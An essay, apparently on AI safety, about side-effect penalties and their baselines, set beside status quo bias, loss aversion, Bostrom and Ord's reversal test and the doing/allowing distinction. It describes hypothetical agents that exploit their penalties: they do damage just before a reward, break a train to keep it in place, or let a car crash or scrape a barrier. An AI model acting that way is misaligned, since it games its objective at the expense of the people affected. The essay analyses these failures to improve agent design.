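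Resetting the reference point after every bet can also give a stable plan, provided the person foresees the resets and weights outcomes by their actual probabilities. But gains on one good bet then never offset losses on another. Consider a coin toss that wins $2 or loses $1. With λ at 2.25 and no curvature in the value function, one toss is worth 1 − 1.125 = −0.125, so a person who resets after each toss refuses every time. Two tosses evaluated together are worth 1 + 0.5 − 1.125 = 0.375, so the person accepts them. Binding limits keep a plan stable without changing the reference point, but they stop people from responding to anything they learn later.

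An agent can make stable plans under any of the baselines if the designer measures deviation by features of the world that don't depend on the agent's abilities, such as the number of whole vases. With a baseline that restarts at each reward, the agent also has to keep track of when the last reward came. Each baseline still has its own faults, so an agent could stick to a plan to put the vase back on the belt, or to do all its damage just before a reward. Someone would also have to choose the features, which relative reachability and attainable utility were meant to make unnecessary.

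## Whether the reference point deserves protection

Preferring the present state is a mistake only if nothing about that state justifies the preference. Status quo bias, which psychologists usually call an error, therefore differs less than it seems to from a side-effect penalty, which designers choose on purpose. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) counts a preference for the status quo as a bias only when it is inappropriate. In one experiment the paper discusses, some students received a mug and others a chocolate bar, and about 90% declined to swap. Bostrom and Ord don't treat this as clear evidence of error, since the students may have grown fond of what they had.

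Fondness is a less likely explanation for the results of a survey of electricity customers in California, who chose among six combinations of price and reliability. One group had reliable service, and the other had cheaper, less reliable service. In the first group, 60.2% preferred their own service and 5.7% preferred the other group's. In the second, 58.3% preferred their own and 5.8% preferred the reliable service. Unless the two groups had very different needs, many of these customers preferred their service because they already had it.

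A side-effect penalty can be unjustified in the same way. It makes sense only if the baseline is better than most of what the agent would otherwise bring about, and a designer needs a reason to believe that.

### What an intact vase tells a robot

Turner and colleagues read each baseline as an assumption about what already suits people. The assumption that the starting state suits them is plausible in a tidy living room but not in a kitchen in the middle of cooking. The stepwise inaction baseline relies on people responding to the agent. If a robot moves a chair and somebody then moves the table to match, the new arrangement deserves protection. But if nobody notices that the chair has moved, its new position is no evidence of what anybody wants.

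*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) bases a method on the idea that people have already arranged the world. In its main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase on the way. The robot can see that the vase is still intact even though Alice has been moving around the room for some time.

How much the robot can learn from this depends on how easily the vase could have broken. Suppose someone who didn't care about the vase would break it on one crossing in five, and someone who cared never would. After ten crossings by someone who didn't care, the vase would have a 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, chance of still being whole. If Alice has crossed ten times and the vase is intact, a robot that started with even odds should now be about 90% sure that she cares. If the vase stands in a corner where Alice never goes,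 the robot learns nothing, because the vase would have survived either way. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives a similar example, in which an untrodden carpet suggests that people have been walking around it.

Shah and colleagues' algorithm does this calculation for whole histories. It describes each state by a list of features, such as the number of broken vases, and assumes that Alice's reward is a weighted sum of them. It also assumes that Alice nearly always takes the best action when the stakes are high and acts almost at random when they are low. For any set of weights, it can then compute how likely Alice was to end up in the state the robot sees by adding up the probabilities of all the histories that lead there. It searches for the weights that make this state most likely. The robot then maximizes a weighted sum of the inferred reward and the reward that the designer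 specified.

Shah and colleagues compared this with two penalties in small gridworlds. One penalizes any change in the features since the start, and the other is relative reachability with an inaction baseline.

| World | Specified reward only | Starting-state penalty | Relative reachability | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the way to the door | fails | passes | passes | passes |
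| Toy train running on a track | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| Apples to harvest, no stated task | fails | fails | fails | passes |
| Train that needs a new battery | fails | fails | fails | passes |
| Vase far from Alice's path | fails | passes | passes | fails |

In the toy train world, the starting-state robot breaks the train at once to keep it where it was. The battery world is a harder case for the inaction baseline. The train stops after ten steps unless somebody gives it a new battery, and the robot's only stated task is to stand by the door. One of two batteries is missing and the train is running, so the algorithm infers that Alice wants it to run, and the robot delivers the other battery. The starting-state and inaction penalties both treat using the battery as a side effect, so robots with those penalties let the train stop. Comparing outcomes with doing nothing doesn't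 account for the fact that the train was running because Alice looked after it.

The penalties do better in the last row. Alice's route never passed the vase, so the fact that it is intact is no evidence that she cares about it, and the robot that relies on inference breaks it. If that robot doesn't know where Alice started, it avoids the vase, because it then considers routes on which she could have broken it. A penalty protects the vase without any evidence that somebody values it, which is an advantage for an agent that knows little about the people around it.

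An inferred reward usually ranks the present state very highly, so a robot following it tends to do nothing. This preference for the status quo is inferred from evidence, so it can be wrong if the robot misjudges how long people have had to arrange things. For example, if the robot believes Alice has had 100 steps and sees only two apples in the basket, it infers that she doesn't much want apples. This kind of error does less harm to its conclusions about what to leave alone, because a vase that has survived for longer is stronger evidence of care.

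Shah and colleagues gave their algorithm hand-picked features and a perfect model of the world. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced both with learned versions and taught simulated robots a skill from a single state. That is impressive, but a single skill is much simpler than the preferences that go into furnishing a house.

### The value of a world without the agent

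*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* extends the argument from the present state to the future. It defines baseline value as the value of what can be expected to happen if nobody deploys the agent, judged by the designer's preferences. An agent that does worse than this baseline is harmful.

The paper gives three reasons why a world without the agent should reflect human preferences. People have already improved it, they will go on improving it, and some of their preferences evolved to fit it. For example, people did not put oxygen in the air, but they need it because they evolved where it was plentiful. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm would miss this preference because it detects only the results of human choices.

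To measure how bad a harmful outcome is, the paper adds a second value, orthogonal value, which is what the designer can expect from a course of events unrelated to human preferences. In the building game Minecraft, this could be the value of a world of random blocks, or one filled with air, in place of a city that players have spent years building. An agent's performance is more catastrophic the further it falls from baseline value towards orthogonal value.

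In a small model of this, the state of the world is a square on a 48-by-48 grid, and the designer likes squares near one random point and dislikes squares near another. People have already brought the world close to the good point, and at each step they have an 80% chance of moving it one square closer. The baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. Of the 7.8, about 4.1 comes from the state people have already reached and 3.7 from the improvements they will make later.

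Under the starting-state baseline, an agent that managed to freeze the world in its starting state would get 4.1, which is 47% of the way down to a world unrelated to human preferences. The exact share depends on numbers chosen for illustration, but wherever people are still improving things, protecting only what they have done so far gives up the improvements they would still make.

The baseline can also be bad, for instance if the world starts near the disliked point and people tend to make it worse. The paper calls such cases contrived. That seems right for the world as a whole, but less so for the places where people use an agent. A hospital might buy one for patients who would otherwise get worse, and a city might want one because a river is about to flood. Baseline value is still a useful minimum there, since an agent that does worse than no agent should not be running, but staying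 close to the baseline would prevent the improvement people wanted the agent for.

### When caution makes sense for people

People have similar reasons for leaving things alone. One is that changing over may be too much trouble. Bostrom and Ord mention the metric system, which few would call inferior but which may not be worth introducing in the United States. Another is that an arrangement may work for reasons nobody has noticed. Evolution had a long time to adjust the size of the heart to the size of the body, so a doctor who wanted to enlarge everybody's heart should expect problems, even without being able to name them.

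A further reason is that some losses are final. Chen's model, in which the game ends if an agent's wealth falls to zero, shows how something that looks like loss aversion can follow from this alone. Far from zero, the agent's value is what it would be if ruin were impossible, minus a shortfall that reflects the remaining danger. Suppose the gamble wins or loses the same amount, with a 65% chance of winning, and the discount factor is 0.95. Each win multiplies the shortfall by some number z below 1, and each loss divides it by z. Today's shortfall has to equal the discounted average of tomorrow's:

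1 = 0.95 · (0.65z + 0.35/z)

This gives z ≈ 0.467. A shortfall of 100 falls to about 47 after a win and rises to about 214 after a loss, so a win reduces it by 53 and a loss increases it by 114, a ratio of 2.14. With equal stakes the ratio is always 1/z, no matter how bad ruin is. It rises from 1.55 when the chance of winning is 55% to 4.34 when the chance is 80%.

A ratio above 2 doesn't make this agent generally cautious, though. In Chen's main example, the gamble adds 5.1 on average and the safe step adds 1. The agent takes the safe step only within 30 units of ruin, where a single loss would end the game.

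The agent also stops being cautious when the safe option would ruin it. In another example, the safe step always loses 16, while the gamble wins 30 40% of the time and otherwise loses 50, for an average loss of 18. When the agent is within 16 units of ruin, the safe step would end the game at once, so it gambles. In all 69 versions in which both options lose on average, the agent gambled when it was closest to ruin.

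The risk of irreversible ruin justifies caution only when ruin is near and there is a safe alternative. It is a good reason for a family not to bet its house, but it doesn't justify refusing to swap a mug for a chocolate bar.

### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord's test is a way to tell whether a preference for the status quo has reasons behind it. Suppose somebody thinks that a safe method of raising human intelligence would have bad consequences overall. The test is to ask whether lowering intelligence would be good. Most people who oppose the increase would also oppose the decrease, which commits them to the view that the present level is a local optimum, meaning that a small change in either direction would make things worse. Very few of the possible levels can be local optima, so it would be a surprising coincidence if the present one were. Anyone who thinks it is should explain why,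 and if they can't, status quo bias is a likely cause of their view.

Loss aversion produces this pattern. In the earlier trade example, a person with λ at 2.25 refused to give up 1 of one good thing for 1.5 of another. The reverse trade, gaining 1 and giving up 1.5, is worth 1 − 3.375 = −2.375. The person refuses both trades, although the first is an improvement, and would refuse both whenever the larger amount is less than 2.25 times the smaller. An agent with a truncated penalty on the same two goods and β at 1 also refuses both, at −0.5 and −2. Almost any starting point would look like a local optimum to either of them.

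The test puts the burden of proof on defenders of the status quo, but they can sometimes meet it. Making everybody four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit, and clothes, buildings and vehicles fit people as they are now. So it is reasonable to oppose a change in height in either direction.

Bostrom and Ord argue that the usual defences of the status quo fail for human intelligence. Evolution adapted people to a life without reading or arithmetic, when food for a larger brain was scarce, and it selects for reproduction over well-being. The harms of changing over would occur once, while the benefits would last. The results could be unexpectedly good as well as unexpectedly bad, so uncertainty is a reason to keep the status quo only if the expected harm is greater than the expected benefit.

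The work of Shah and colleagues suggests another way to pass. People can move a vase or adjust a thermostat whenever they like, so its current position or setting is probably close to a local optimum for them. Until recently, nobody could adjust human intelligence in this way, so its present level is much weaker evidence of what is best. A side-effect penalty is therefore most justified for things that people can easily change and have chosen not to. Relative reachability and attainable utility with random goals do not distinguish these things from others.

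### What the test implies for each baseline

Bostrom and Ord also describe a double reversal test. A poison gets into the water supply and will slightly damage everybody's brain. Doctors have a safe therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to offset the damage, and most people would surely want it. Many years later, the poison is about to disappear. Since the therapy still works, people will become more intelligent than ever before unless somebody adds new poison. Hardly anyone would want to add it. Letting the poison disappear has the same result as giving the therapy to people who were never poisoned, so Bostrom and Ord conclude that this would be good too.

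They point out that the story combines two ideas of the status quo, the present level of intelligence (the starting-state baseline) and the level that will result if nobody intervenes (the inaction baseline). Suppose the average score is 100, the poison takes away 10 and the therapy adds 10. The table shows what agents would choose with no task and a penalty based only on this score, if the baseline is reset at each decision. The stepwise baseline gives the same answers as the inaction baseline because each case involves a single action.

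| | Poison arrives: give therapy? | Poison fades: add more? | No poison: give therapy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and Ord | yes | no | yes |
| Starting state, absolute | yes | yes | no |
| Starting state, truncated | yes | indifferent | indifferent |
| Inaction, absolute | no | no | no |
| Inaction, truncated | indifferent | no | indifferent |

The two agents with absolute penalties are consistent, since one always keeps the score at 100 and the other never intervenes, but each gives an answer that most people would find absurd. People avoid both answers by switching reference points, protecting the present level when it is about to fall and not intervening when it is about to rise. The double reversal test is meant to identify people who do this and still reject the therapy in the third case.

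A truncated penalty is consistent with Bostrom and Ord's answers, but no penalty produces the "yes" in the last column, because a penalty can only count against an option. Any reason to improve on the baseline has to come from the task reward.

Telling which changes are improvements also takes some knowledge of human values. Krakovna agreed in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, saying that an impact measure that leaves out human values probably can't be useful. She recalled Armstrong's example of an agent that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Whether that matters depends on whether the bucket held ordinary water or some special kind that people wanted to keep. If designers have to teach the agent about human preferences anyway, a separate penalty may seem unnecessary. Krakovna tentatively answered that a separate term for low impact would make the agent's reward easier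 for people to interpret.

### When doing nothing causes a crash

The highway example from Lindner and colleagues is a harder case for inaction baselines. Suppose the car is coming to a bend and will crash if the agent does nothing. A crash does 10 units of damage to the car, scraping along the barrier does 1, and steering cleanly around the bend does none. With β at 1, the penalties are:

| Baseline | Penalty | Let it crash | Scrape the barrier | Steer cleanly |
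|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise inaction | truncated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stepwise inaction | absolute | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| Keep to the road | truncated or absolute | 10 | 1 | 0 |

With the truncated penalty, the agent still avoids the crash if it earns a reward for arriving. But scraping the barrier adds no penalty, because the car would have been wrecked anyway, so the agent will scrape it if that saves a second. With the absolute penalty, saving the car counts as a large impact. The agent then prefers scraping to clean steering, and it lets the car crash unless the task reward is large enough. Comparing each option with keeping to the road ranks the options correctly.

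Krakovna and colleagues reply that a baseline should only filter out events the agent did not cause. An agent penalized for those events too would have a reason to interfere with other people. Such a baseline also doesn't depend on the task, so a designer could use the same one for an agent that cleans and one that makes deliveries.

This is a good reply for a robot that watches a stranger's car go off the road. It is much less convincing when the agent is driving, because the agent is the reason the car is moving. A baseline of inaction from the start of the trip handles this case correctly, since the car would still be parked. Lindner and colleagues point out that this baseline doesn't help if the agent takes over from a human driver at full speed, because doing nothing from that moment also ends in a crash.

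Armstrong and Levinstein's original comparison, with a world in which the AI never came on, works better here. In that world the human would have kept driving, so the crash counts fully against the agent. The moving car is therefore an objection mainly to the no-op, rather than to every form of inaction. But the comparison gets harder to make over time. After ten years without the AI, the owner might have sold the car or moved closer to work, and nobody can say what the roads would look like. Krakovna also said on AXRP that doing nothing is usually well defined in toy environments but not in the real world.

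### Doing harm and letting it happen

Krakovna's reply relies on the distinction between doing harm and letting it happen, which moral philosophers have long argued about. Many people think doing harm is worse. Others hold that the two are equally bad if the motive and the result are the same.

Ordinary moral judgments often follow the first view. In *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) gave people pairs of options that differed in whether somebody acted, while intentions, motives and consequences stayed the same. Participants often rated the harmful omission as less immoral, or less bad as a decision, than the equally harmful act. Those who did also tended to say that omissions don't cause outcomes, a belief close to the reasoning behind the inaction baseline.

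That many people share a judgment doesn't make it correct. *The omission strategy* starts from the finding that people condemn a poisoner more than somebody who withholds the antidote from a poisoning victim, even when intention and outcome are the same. It proposes that people choose omissions because they are condemned less for them. If so, the preference may have more to do with avoiding blame than with how bad the harm is. An agent has no reputation of its own to protect, but its manufacturer does, and might like a baseline under which the agent's failures to help never count.

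The distinction between acting and allowing also limits the double reversal test. Bostrom and Ord accept that, for someone who draws this distinction, giving people a therapy could differ morally from merely letting them recover. They claim that the expected consequences do not differ in any way that could plausibly decide the matter.

A designer can have a practical reason to use the distinction between actions and omissions without believing in it as a moral principle. An agent held responsible for every harm it could prevent would have a reason to supervise everybody, and might take away a diner's plate because the food was unhealthy. Agents also often misunderstand what people want, and an agent that mostly keeps out of other people's affairs limits the damage from its misunderstandings. This argument appeals only to consequences, so even someone who thinks omissions are as bad as actions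 could accept it.

The practical reason is weaker when other people have stopped looking after something because the agent has taken over. A swimmer relies on the lifeguard, and a passenger relies on the driver. If the agent is driving and does nothing, it isn't leaving the decision to people who know better, because nobody else is steering. The battery-powered train is a milder case, but if Alice has handed it over to the robot, letting it stop is hard to describe as staying out of her way.

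### The normal course of action

For agents with such responsibilities, a better baseline may be what someone in that position would normally do. Definitions of harm that use a default action already allow this. The doctor's default, for example, is the treatment in the guidelines. On the bend, the normal action is to keep to the road, and the last row of the car table shows the effect of using that as the baseline.

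People seem to use normal behaviour as a reference point too. Kahneman and Miller (1986), in *Norm Theory*, proposed that people judge an event against the alternatives it brings to mind, either similar experiences they remember or other ways things could have gone. A bad result hurts more when something unusual led to it. For example, a driver who has an accident on an unfamiliar route home is likely to regret the choice more than a driver who has one on the usual route. *The impact of past behaviour normality on regret* (2018) repeated three classic experiments with 684 participants and again found more regret after exceptional behaviour than after routine behaviour.

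An earlier section used norm theory to explain why actions often look worse than omissions: it is easy to imagine not having done something. But the theory doesn't always make inaction the reference point. Drivers normally steer, so letting go of the wheel is the exception. People who compare a crash with normal driving will therefore blame a driver who did nothing, whereas a side-effect penalty measured against inaction at the last step would not count the crash against that driver.

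A designer can't simply take a baseline from the psychological theory, because Kahneman and Miller describe norms that people construct on the spot, in response to what has happened. A side-effect penalty needs its baseline before the agent acts, or the agent can't take the penalty into account. So someone has to specify normal behaviour for situations that nobody has seen yet.

Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could write a policy known to be safe, but add that this takes a long time and isn't always possible. They regard safe baselines for continuous control, such as driving, as an open problem. In 2021, Vanessa Kosoy proposed measuring an agent against one that always hands the decision over to a human. This would suit an agent that takes over a moving car, as long as a human there can still drive. A designer could also train a model on ordinary human driving and use its choices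 as the baseline.

All of these give up one advantage of doing nothing as a baseline, which is that it doesn't depend on the task. They also bring back status quo bias, this time toward normal practice, which can be bad. If drivers usually go too fast past a school, an agent that does the same incurs no penalty, and with an absolute penalty it may incur one for slowing down. The reversal test also applies to the usual speed. If driving a little faster and driving a little slower both seem worse, there should be a reason, such as danger to children at higher speeds and traffic jams at lower ones. If the only reason is that everybody drives at that speed, the baseline doesn't deserve much protection.
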